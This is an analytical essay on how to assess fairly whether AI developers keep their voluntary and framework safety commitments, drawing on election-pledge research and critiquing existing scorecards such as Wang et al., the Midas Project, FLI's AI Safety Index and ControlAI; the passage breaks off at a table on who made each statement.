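# How to Measure Fairly Whether AI Developers Keep Their Public Safety Commitments

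## What AI companies have promised, and how election pledges are studied

Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable AI have made many public commitments about safety. A commitment is a public statement by an AI company that it will or won't do something that outsiders can later check, such as testing a model before release or withholding one that turns out to be too dangerous. Most of these commitments are voluntary. No court rules on whether a company kept them, so the judgments come mainly from journalists, researchers and campaigners, who each use their own methods.

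Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied whether parties fulfil the pledges in their election programmes. This field, called pledge research, has written rules for identifying pledges, grading them and checking the graders. Those rules are a good starting point for judging AI companies, as long as evaluators allow for the differences between companies and parties.

AI companies have made commitments to governments, in safety policies of their own, and in single public statements.

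### Commitments to governments

Four sets of commitments to governments mattered most in early December 2026.

| Commitments | Date | Companies | When they fall due or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | 7, then 8 more in September 2023 | End once equivalent regulation is in force |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Safety framework due by the AI summit in France, February 2025; no end date |
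| White House accord | September 2026 | 6 | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | 9 or 10 | No dates |

The Biden administration published the eight commitments of the 2023 set in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They range from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) to building AI that helps with problems such as climate change. Some are specific enough to check. For example, companies undertook to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", so a checker can look for a report with each new model. The commitment to prioritise research on societal risks is much vaguer, since a company could cite almost any research project as evidence for it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial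 Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe.

The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024, go further. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks, with thresholds above which it would consider the risk intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could find no way to keep the risk below its thresholds.

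Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* that on 29 September President Trump published a new set of commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The document covered internal controls and independent audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), the administration announced no means of enforcing it. At first it also had no dates. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee. None of these steps was due yet when Stan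 wrote.

In Paris on 9 November, AI developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training; the full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A few weeks later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after King Charles invited AI developers to a meeting. The principles are a borderline case in this group because the foundation is not a government and, as LaCasse noted in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

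Published accounts of these documents disagree on basic facts. The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Declaration lists nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted a tenth, Sakana AI. Stan listed SpaceX among the six signatories of the White House accord, but Hiscott and Hendrycks listed xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead. LaCasse called the December deadlines binding, while Stan called them voluntary. Anyone grading a company has to start from the signed text and the official list of signatories, because a news story may name the wrong company or misstate the promise.

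The older commitments arguably still apply. In 2023 the companies said they intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The United States had no such federal law in late September 2026, when Duball described Congress as at an impasse and the president as opposed to legislation. Whether state laws count is debatable, and a grader has to decide that before grading anything released since. The Seoul commitments have no end date, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration cited them as groundwork for their own commitments.

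### Companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Under most frameworks, the company names the capabilities that worry it, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against those thresholds. When a model crosses one, the company has to add protections against misuse and theft of the model, and it has to stop if those protections fall short. One threshold in OpenAI's framework is a model's ability to give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

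The last step is the most consequential, and it is conditional. In its framework, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the "critical" risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The "if" part of such a commitment is its trigger. Until a model reaches the threshold, Meta can neither keep nor break this commitment.

The first of these frameworks appeared in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had one by December 2025. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

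Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some places now require them. Since January 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York will require large developers to publish frameworks from 1 January 2027, and that a similar law takes effect in Illinois at about the same time. Companies still largely choose what goes in their frameworks, but a Californian developer that departs from its own may now be breaking the law, which gives it a reason to write cautiously.

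### Single public statements

Companies and their leaders also talk about safety in blog posts, interviews and press conferences. After the White House meeting in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the industry would advance the technology, and added, "we're going to do it responsibly and safely". It would be hard to say what evidence could show that Huang had failed to keep this apparent commitment, because people disagree about what counts as responsible.

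Other statements are far more specific. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Someone with access to the company's records could check whether it did. Statements like this are easy to miss because no official list of them exists. Each one stays in force until any period it names runs out or the company withdraws it.

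### How pledge research works

Researchers who study election pledges first identify the pledges in a party's election programme, counting only statements specific enough for evidence to show whether the promised thing happened. They then use legislation, ministerial decrees, budget data and other records from the party's time in office to grade each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. The better studies also check that researchers working separately reach the same result.

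Gerald Pomper's *Elections in America* (1968), which examined the pledges of American parties, was one of the earliest studies of this kind. In 1996 Terry Royed compared Britain under Margaret Thatcher with the United States under Ronald Reagan. Other researchers studied single countries, but they did not all define a pledge in the same way, so differences in scores between countries might have reflected only their different definitions.

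Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) agreed on common definitions and covered over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. An earlier manuscript of the study, *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, reports the results in detail, with somewhat lower totals (18,743 pledges and 54 campaigns). Parties that entered government had made 8,547 of those pledges and fulfilled 5,044 of them (59%) at least partly.

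Rates varied widely around the average. British governing parties, which governed alone with a majority in every period studied, at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges. In Sweden the figure was 87% for parties governing alone without a majority and 68% for a majority coalition. Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy had the lowest rates. A party that governs alone does not have to compromise on its programme with coalition partners, and this mattered more than whether it had a majority in parliament.

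Economic growth and a longer time in office also helped. Thomson and colleagues handled these circumstances in a way worth copying. They first recorded whether what was promised had happened, and did not upgrade a pledge because a recession had made it harder to fulfil. They then used growth, time in office and type of government to explain why some parties did better than others. This lets readers see the grade separately from any excuse for it.

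The kind of pledge also affected the result. In 755 cases the party had promised only to keep things as they were, and governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89% of these pledges. Without them, the overall rate falls from 59% to 56%. The drop is small because such pledges were rare in the election programmes. They may be more common among AI companies. At Seoul the signatories affirmed, among other things, that they would implement "current best practices", which a company already following those practices could do by continuing as before.

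### What people believe about promises, and what the counts show

Most people would have guessed a figure lower than 59%. Thomson and colleagues cite an international survey of 33 countries. In 31 of them, more people disagreed than agreed that elected members of parliament try to keep their election promises. Naurin, Royed and Thomson (2019), in *Party Mandates and Democracy*, a book from the same project, write that citizens in most countries believe governing parties usually break their promises, although the parties mostly keep them.

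The two measurements are not exactly comparable. The survey question was about whether politicians try to keep their promises, and it covered all members of parliament, including those in opposition, who have much less power to deliver. The 59% also includes pledges that parties only partly fulfilled, so a voter who counts those as broken would arrive at a lower number. Even so, the results for Britain and Sweden are hard to reconcile with a general belief that politicians do not keep their promises.

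One likely reason for the gap is that news outlets report broken promises but rarely report kept ones. In the same data, governing parties left 3,503 pledges unfulfilled. A fully sourced list of those pledges would be accurate and damning, but it would not show readers that the parties had at least partly fulfilled some 5,000 others.

Lists of AI companies' broken promises have the same limitation. A list that sets companies' statements beside later conduct that seems to contradict them can be right about every case and still not show how often companies keep their commitments, because that requires counting the kept ones too. A full count might still show that AI companies keep their commitments much less often than British governments did.

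### How a company differs from a party

A party makes pledges before an election and usually has until the next one to keep them. Most commitments by AI companies have no such end point. The 2023 commitment to publish a report applies to every new model within its scope for as long as the commitment lasts. A company can keep it for three years and break it in the fourth, so any grade is valid only as of a stated date.

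Parties also tend to put their pledges in one programme, so researchers can agree on which document to read. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all four sets of commitments in the table above, each has a safety framework, and their executives speak in public nearly every week, so the same promise can appear several times. Companies promised in 2023, and again at Seoul and in Paris, to report on their models' capabilities and limitations. A grader who counts this as three commitments will reward or punish a company three times for the same behaviour.

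An AI company can also replace its safety framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic and others have done, and the new version may omit what the old one promised. An election programme stays as voters read it, even if the party later abandons a pledge in office. The Seoul signatories openly reserved some freedom to revise their approaches, which they said "may evolve in the future", and undertook to explain any changes publicly.

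A governing party may need a coalition partner or a majority in parliament before it can act, but a company can publish a report or hire an auditor without anyone's vote. Lack of power is therefore a weaker excuse for a company than for a junior coalition party, although pressure from competitors may limit companies in a similar way.

The hardest difference to work around is the evidence. Anyone can read a government's laws, decrees and budgets, but much of what AI companies have promised takes place inside the company. Under the 2023 commitments, for instance, only staff whose job requires it should have access to the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Outsiders cannot see who has access. The Seoul commitments include public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.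 Someone grading AI companies should expect to write "cannot be verified" far more often than a political scientist studying election pledges.

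## How AI companies' promises have been assessed so far

Academics, watchdogs and campaigners have used very different methods to assess whether AI companies do what they say. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices as a whole. *Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, lists companies' statements beside later conduct that seems to contradict them, but gives no grades.

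| Assessment | Companies | What it covers | Evidence | Best and worst results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes/no indicators drawn from eight commitments | Companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| The Midas Project | 16 | Safety frameworks due by 10 February 2025 | Published frameworks, and signs of implementation where there are any | Anthropic B-, six companies F |
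| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 37 indicators of safety practice | Public documents, press reports and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |
| ControlAI | 2 | Apparent contradictions | Public statements, product releases and lobbying | No grades |

### What each assessment counts

The 2023 commitments don't specify what a company must do to keep them, so Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 short excerpts and asked a yes-or-no question about each. One sentence, for example, became four questions because it commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy, and protecting children. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

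Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

Pledge research grades partial fulfilment separately, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no score. Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no scoring loses information, but argue that narrow, specific questions leave less to the scorer's judgement. A zero can therefore mean different things. Adobe got no point for internal red-teaming because it described the practice without making clear which risks it covered, while Palantir got none because the researchers found nothing about it.

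The Midas Project had an easier starting point, since the Seoul signatories had promised a particular document by a particular date. It reported that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. A few weeks later, in March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents, showed only four of the original 16 with no framework: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR also noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. Companies that published in between may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably arises because the Midas Project also counted companies whose frameworks lacked something they had promised.

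The tracker's letter grades also judge quality. Its maker, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director (tylerjohnston on the forum LessWrong), called it "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written", and of their implementation where there was evidence. He told readers not to take the grades too seriously. A company that met the deadline could therefore still get a poor grade if its framework was thin. That is partly fair, because the Seoul text also specifies what a framework should contain. But the press release gives the grades without the rules behind them, and refers readers to the tracker's website for the details of each rating.

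The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed companies more broadly, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute says its risk assessment area focuses on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". One indicator concerns the Seoul commitments. Others concern things that no company had promised in the White House or Seoul texts, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

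The grade therefore doesn't measure the share of its promises that a company kept. A company could make two modest commitments, keep both and still get an F, or break several commitments and still do well because its safety practices are strong. A headline such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* makes this difference easy to miss.

Readers also cannot tell how much a company's commitments affected its grade, for example how much the Seoul indicator contributed to Anthropic's C+ or Mistral's F. The reviewers gave each company one letter per area and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. Not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the letters, first across reviewers and then across areas, and kept the individual grades confidential.

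ControlAI records only apparent contradictions. In September 2025 its page had eight distinct entries, four on Anthropic and four on OpenAI. Most did not involve a commitment.

One entry does look like a broken commitment. According to ControlAI, Anthropic said it would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, then announced that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The announcement is in Anthropic's own words, but the commitment is ControlAI's paraphrase, so a grader would need the original wording, including any conditions, before marking it as not kept.

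Two entries record what may be changes of opinion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that AI going badly would mean "lights out for all of us". He later named effects on the industry as his worst fear, and said that artificial general intelligence would "change the world much less than we think". He may have changed his mind, or only what he says in public. Readers may well want to know about the change, but he had not promised to keep his earlier view.

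Four of the eight entries concern lobbying. For example, ControlAI writes that Anthropic called on governments to create testing and auditing regimes, then lobbied against the testing and auditing that California had proposed. That may be hypocritical, but it isn't a broken promise, and a company can consistently want regulation and dislike a particular bill. The last entry concerns OpenAI, which had said that its nonprofit status let it "stay accountable to humanity as a whole". Altman later told shareholders that it was considering becoming a for-profit corporation. It is debatable whether the first statement was a promise to remain a nonprofit, and Altman said only that OpenAI was considering the change.

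### What they accept as evidence

Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had deliberately published, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They reasoned that this treats companies equally, since each can raise its score by publishing more. They searched blog posts, technical reports and policies by hand, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

The drawback is that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company could have done much of the rest in private and scored zero for it. The researchers acknowledge this, but the percentages circulate without that explanation. Apple's 13% means that it had published sufficient evidence for 13% of the indicators, but a reader who sees only the number will probably assume that Apple broke most of its promises.

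The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where most of the companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might weaken its defences by describing them in full, but they point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. This is a reasonable complaint about disclosure, but it is weak evidence of how well any company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute lacked the same information, so it left investment in weight security out of its grades.

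Wang and colleagues' rule could also work in a company's favour, because they gave credit for any step in line with a commitment, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. ControlAI's method would instead list the encryption and leave out the partnerships. A grader needs both facts to judge whether Meta kept the commitment.

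The Future of Life Institute considered a much wider range of evidence, including press investigations and other researchers' tests of the models. It also surveyed the companies about matters they rarely disclose, such as their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The survey partly fills the gap left by Wang and colleagues, but the institute could not verify individual answers and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It acknowledged that it often could not distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

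Assessors can miss a published document. After Johnston announced the tracker, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in a reply that xAI did have a policy, contrary to what the tracker showed, and that the description of Google DeepMind's framework did not reflect its latest update. He added that he had also had trouble finding xAI's policy. Missing a document is a serious mistake for a tracker that must first establish whether one exists, though it is easy to correct. The Midas Project's press release, issued nine days after the deadline, still listed xAI among the companies that fell short. That could still be correct, since a company can publish a policy that lacks some of what it promised.

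### What they found

Companies in Wang and colleagues' study scored 53% on average, and none satisfied all 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the study's cut-off, so the researchers suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business better. Apple had only about five months, which may explain some of its low score.

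All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. They have a commercial reason to, and most would presumably have done it without any commitment, much as a political party can easily keep a pledge to leave things as they are. By contrast, no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education. The researchers gave OpenAI no credit for it because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its limitations or impact, though another scorer might have been more generous.

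The study's abstract gives the average score for model-weight security as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The figures differ because of how the researchers scored Palantir, which, to their knowledge, does not develop frontier models. They counted it as zero for the first figure (16.7% before rounding) and gave it full marks by default for the second. Giving it full marks raises Palantir's own score from 37% to 47%, but raises the overall mean only from 52.7% to 53.3%. The researchers also gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or images.

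The Midas Project found some strengths in the frameworks companies had published by February 2025. Several, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks and the risk of models acting on their own. But it judged every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. Johnston found both compliance and quality much worse than he would have hoped. He wrote that many people seemed to expect such policies to make companies compete on safety, but he saw little urgency or rigour.

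Johnston was also troubled by the wording of two frameworks that appeared just before the deadline. Meta promised certain security measures only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". These are escape clauses, which let a company depart from a commitment in stated circumstances. Johnston asked whether a document with such a clause fulfils the Seoul commitment at all, since he could find nothing in the Seoul text that let a company abandon its promises when others did worse. That is a good question that a letter grade can't answer. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, nonetheless cites the tracker.

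Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's results, but with much less flattering marks. OpenAI's C is compatible with its 83% from Wang and colleagues, which means that by the end of 2024 OpenAI had documented most of the fairly modest things it promised in 2023. The C is the reviewers' opinion of its safety practices in mid-2026, judged against standards it had not necessarily agreed to meet.

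The institute's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute traces Anthropic's retreat to version 3.0 of the company's safety framework. One or more reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

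Weakening a pledge to pause is different from breaking it. A company breaks the pledge if a model reaches the threshold for pausing and the company continues anyway. If the company weakens the pledge beforehand, it may never break a pledge, but people who relied on the original have still lost what they were promised. An assessment that rates pledges only as "kept" or "broken" can't record this change, and a single grade for overall safety practice hides it.

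Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The offers did not define what would start or end a pause, and they would be almost impossible to grade in their present form.

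### How companies responded, and who is judging them

Several companies have published their own accounts of how they met the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of them. Meta counted releasing documents about its models' capabilities and limitations as sharing information. The researchers credited this as public reporting instead, because they read the information-sharing commitment as requiring more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. In both cases, the company and the researchers agreed on the facts but differed over what the commitment required.

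They had a higher opinion of a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken on each. They did not endorse the company's claims, but such a page gives outsiders something to check. Journalists have also had some success asking companies directly. Wang and colleagues report that when *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories for the first anniversary of the commitments, all but Inflection replied.

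Mistral, which came last in the *AI Safety Index*, argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index's method penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so its customers can decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to build around it. The company also argued that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

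The complaint has some force for indicators such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards by further training, which is far harder to do once the weights are public. It has little bearing on whether a company has a safety framework. By signing the Seoul commitments, Mistral promised to publish one by February 2025. A month after that deadline, METR listed Mistral as not having published one, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that it publish a full framework. Openness doesn't explain this, since Meta had also released open models and did publish a framework.

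The assessors are also advocates. The Future of Life Institute says the Index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards, and in early 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. ControlAI also campaigns, and the Midas Project exists to pressure technology companies.

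None of this makes their findings false. The institute publishes its evidence and says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. But an organisation's views can still affect a result through its choice of what to measure. Two of the institute's indicators cover a company's stance on AI safety legislation and its support for the call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with it about policy. Wang and colleagues had less freedom to choose what to measure, because they took their indicators from a text the companies had signed.

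### The objection to lists of broken promises

Even if every entry in a catalogue of inconsistencies is accurate, the catalogue doesn't show how many commitments the company made or how many it kept. ControlAI's entry on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would read the same whether Anthropic had broken one commitment out of two or one out of two hundred. Companies that talk constantly about safety give critics plenty of material for such a list, and a company that has promised nothing can't appear in it at all. If lists like this shape reputations, it makes sense for companies to promise less.

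The critic can add that many commitments are conditional: some apply only after a trigger occurs, and others contain an escape clause. Google, for example, warned that it might hold back on a safeguard if its rivals had not adopted it, so doing that would not break its commitment. A compiler who quotes a promise without its condition may wrongly report it as broken.

A catalogue also compares an old statement with recent conduct and omits what happened in between. A law may have replaced the commitment, as the 2023 signatories expected, or research may have shown that the promised safeguard does not work. Keeping to the original words could then be pointless or even harmful. A company that changed its approach and published its reasons, as the Seoul text in AGORA allows, would look the same in a catalogue as one that changed its approach without saying so.

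This objection is strong, but it doesn't defeat catalogues that claim little. ControlAI says its collection shows that what companies say "doesn't always match what they do", and a single sound entry is enough to establish that. Conditions don't always excuse a company either. A company deserves little credit for honouring a condition like Meta's "commercially practicable", which, Johnston wrote, amounts to promising something only if it turns out to be in Meta's interest.

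The objection applies fully to ControlAI. Its page has no count of kept commitments, and its entries, which pair what a company said with what it did, are too short to include conditions on the commitment or events in between.

The point about the denominator doesn't apply to Wang and colleagues, because they asked the same 30 questions of every company and recorded the successes. Their handling of conditions is more open to criticism. The commitments covered only new models more powerful than the leading ones at the time, or, for the companies that joined in September 2023, more powerful than the company's own best, but the researchers scored each company's flagship model as of December 2024. Later events matter less to their result, since they stopped collecting evidence less than 18 months after the first companies signed, but the scores don't measure the companies' conduct today.

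The Midas Project's tracker also had a denominator, the 16 companies with the same deadline. The promise to publish a framework by that date was unconditional, so a company that published nothing can't claim that a condition for publishing was never met. A bigger risk is that the tracker goes out of date. Johnston said he planned to update it as companies released or changed their policies. Without those updates, a company that published a month late would look the same as one that never published.

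Most of the objection does not apply to the Future of Life Institute's overall grades, because they are not a list of broken promises. The objection does apply to the institute's finding about pledges to pause. The institute names four companies that retreated and mentions that some of them cited competitors, which gives the critic some of the information they want about conditions and changed circumstances. But it does not compare those four retreats with the number of commitments the same companies kept.

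## Deciding which statements count as commitments

Grading a company requires a list of what it promised, and the choice of entries can decide the result. The company will look unreliable if the list comes from promises that reporters noticed because it broke them, and will probably look better than it should if the list comes from its own press releases. Pledge researchers have written rules for choosing entries, which need only a few changes to work for AI companies.

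### Step 1: fix the sources and dates

Pledge researchers usually list every pledge in a party's election programme, regardless of what happened to it later. Someone evaluating AI companies can do the same by naming the sources in advance. These might be every text the company agreed with a government, every version of its safety framework and every post about safety on its own website, between two stated dates. The same rule has to apply to every company. The evaluator should save a copy of each document, since companies edit their web pages, and finish the list of commitments before collecting any evidence of conduct. Ideally, one person draws up the list and another grades the companies. A team too small for that can publish the list before grading, so that outsiders can point out what is missing.

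Searching the news for commitments would produce a skewed sample. Müller (2019), in *Accountability and the Democratic Mandate*, collected almost 500,000 newspaper statements about political promises in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom, from 33 periods between general elections. A program classified a statement as reporting a broken promise if it contained a word for a promise and a word suggesting failure, and as reporting a fulfilled promise if the second word suggested success. Newspapers reported broken promises 1.5 to 2 times as often as fulfilled ones.

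The imbalance was larger in the version later published in a journal. Müller (2020), in *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled promises*, found that newspapers focused on broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as much as on fulfilled ones on average, based on over 430,000 statements. All 22 newspapers focused more on broken promises, and for two British tabloids, *The Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*, the figure was 3.5 to 4 times.

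Suppose a government keeps 60 of its 100 pledges, about the average that Thomson and colleagues found, and newspapers print two reports of broken pledges for every report of a kept one. A broken pledge then gets, on average, three times as much coverage as a kept one. Someone who sampled those reports would conclude that the government had broken two-thirds of its pledges, when it had broken 40%.

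Müller's method may overstate the imbalance somewhat, because the program misses a fulfilled promise when a journalist reports, for example, that taxes have fallen without mentioning the promise to cut them. Technology reporters may also cover promises differently from political reporters. But the direction of the bias is consistent enough that an evaluator shouldn't rely on news stories to decide what goes on the list.

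News is still useful for finding statements. In Müller's data, over 90% of the coverage concerned promises without mentioning whether they had been kept. *Media logic in the coverage of election promises*, a comparison of the Netherlands and the United States, deliberately took its promises from newspapers because citizens mostly learn about them there. An evaluator could likewise search the news for AI companies' promises, using search terms that don't favour broken ones, and then look up the original wording.

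Existing lists can also save time. AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies, lists their commitments on a page separate from its scorecard, and its author asked readers to report any that were missing. The page is meant for commitments that bear on AI safety and extreme risks "or otherwise notable". That last criterion could skew the list toward broken promises, because a promise often becomes notable only when a company breaks it.

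### Step 2: test the wording

Thomson and colleagues count a statement as a pledge if it commits a party to one particular action or outcome that "can be clearly determined to have occurred or not". So a pledge has to express an intention about the future and be testable.

The requirement that a commitment concern the future can exclude much of a document. Müller classified the sentences of over 1,200 party manifestos and found that, on average, only about half of a manifesto's sentences concerned the future. In the rest, parties described the present, took credit for what they had done or blamed their opponents. AI companies' safety documents also mix promises with descriptions of current practice, so coders have to separate the two.

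Whether a statement can be tested matters more than how firmly it is worded. Thomson and colleagues accept "we support" and "we favor" as well as "we will", provided that the party backs the action or outcome unequivocally. If a party supports abolishing a particular tax, a researcher can check whether the tax still exists. But Thomson and colleagues reject the firmly worded "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families", because a researcher could not tell from any law or budget whether a government had shown respect.

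For AI companies, "we plan to" and "we aim to" count as commitments when a specific action follows, but "we may" and "we are exploring" do not, because they leave open whether the company intends to act. If "aim to" did not count, a company could avoid assessment by using it in place of every "will".

One reasonable objection to counting plans is that companies may stop publishing them if evaluators treat every plan as a promise, and outsiders would then know less. AI Lab Watch argues that companies should sometimes explain what they plan to do in various situations, and should distinguish this from making binding commitments. It is probably best to count plans but mark them as softly worded, so that readers can see a company's results with and without them. If a company states outright that something is not a commitment, the coder should leave it out of the score.

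The same test applies to companies' goals. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework introduced roadmaps of goals that the company will publish and grade itself against. The promise to publish and self-grade is a firm commitment that anyone can check. A goal in the roadmap counts as a softly worded commitment if it specifies a particular result, but doesn't count as a commitment if it only gives a direction, such as better security.

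A statement can be testable even if outsiders have no evidence about it. Whether only certain employees can access a model's weights has a definite answer, although the public can't see it. Such a statement belongs on the list, even though the grader may later have to mark it "cannot be verified". If coders dropped it at this stage, companies would face no questions about the promises on which they disclose the least.

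### Step 3: split compound statements and merge duplicates

Companies often put several promises in one sentence. A coder should split a statement wherever a company could keep one part and break another. Wang and colleagues, for example, drew four indicators from the White House sentence on trust and safety teams. They made none from the sentence's fifth item, a promise to manage AI's risks proactively, which does little more than summarize the others.

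When a commitment lists actions joined by "or", a company that takes any one of them should get full marks. The White House commitment on outside reporting of flaws let companies either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws, or include AI systems in an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got half marks. Companies averaged 34.4% on this commitment and eight of the 16 scored zero, which means three of the other eight got full marks and five got half. If the researchers had treated the two actions as alternatives, all eight companies that scored above zero would have got full marks, and the average would have been 50%.

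Splitting also affects how much each subject counts. Wang and colleagues drew seven of their 30 indicators from the commitment on public reporting and only two from the one on outside reporting of flaws, so a company's total depended much more on what it published about its models than on how it handled outside reporting. Evaluators can't avoid this entirely, but they should record which entries came from the same original commitment so that anyone can regroup them.

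Merging deals with the opposite problem, when a company makes the same promise in several places. Thomson and colleagues treat two pledges as similar if fulfilling one would at least partly fulfil the other. In their example, one party promises to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% and another promises to cut it to 17.5%. When governing parties had made similar pledges, they counted them as one in most of their statistical analysis. They used the wording of the prime minister's party, or of the larger party if neither held that post.

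An AI company makes all its own promises, so no other party's wording should take precedence. When versions of a promise differ, the fairest choice is to grade the most demanding one still in force and list the others beside it with their dates. If a company promised the equivalent of a 15% limit in its safety framework and a 17.5% limit in a text it signed with a government, delivering 17.5% would only partly keep its promise. Identical promises by different companies should count separately, because each company is responsible for its own conduct.

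### Step 4: record who spoke

A party clearly stands behind its election programme, but an AI company's statements can come from official policies, blog posts, executives or hundreds of employees who post online, and they don't all bind the company to the same degree. For each statement, the coder should record who made it and where. Five levels are probably enough to classify how strongly a statement binds the company.

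| Level | Who made the statement | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
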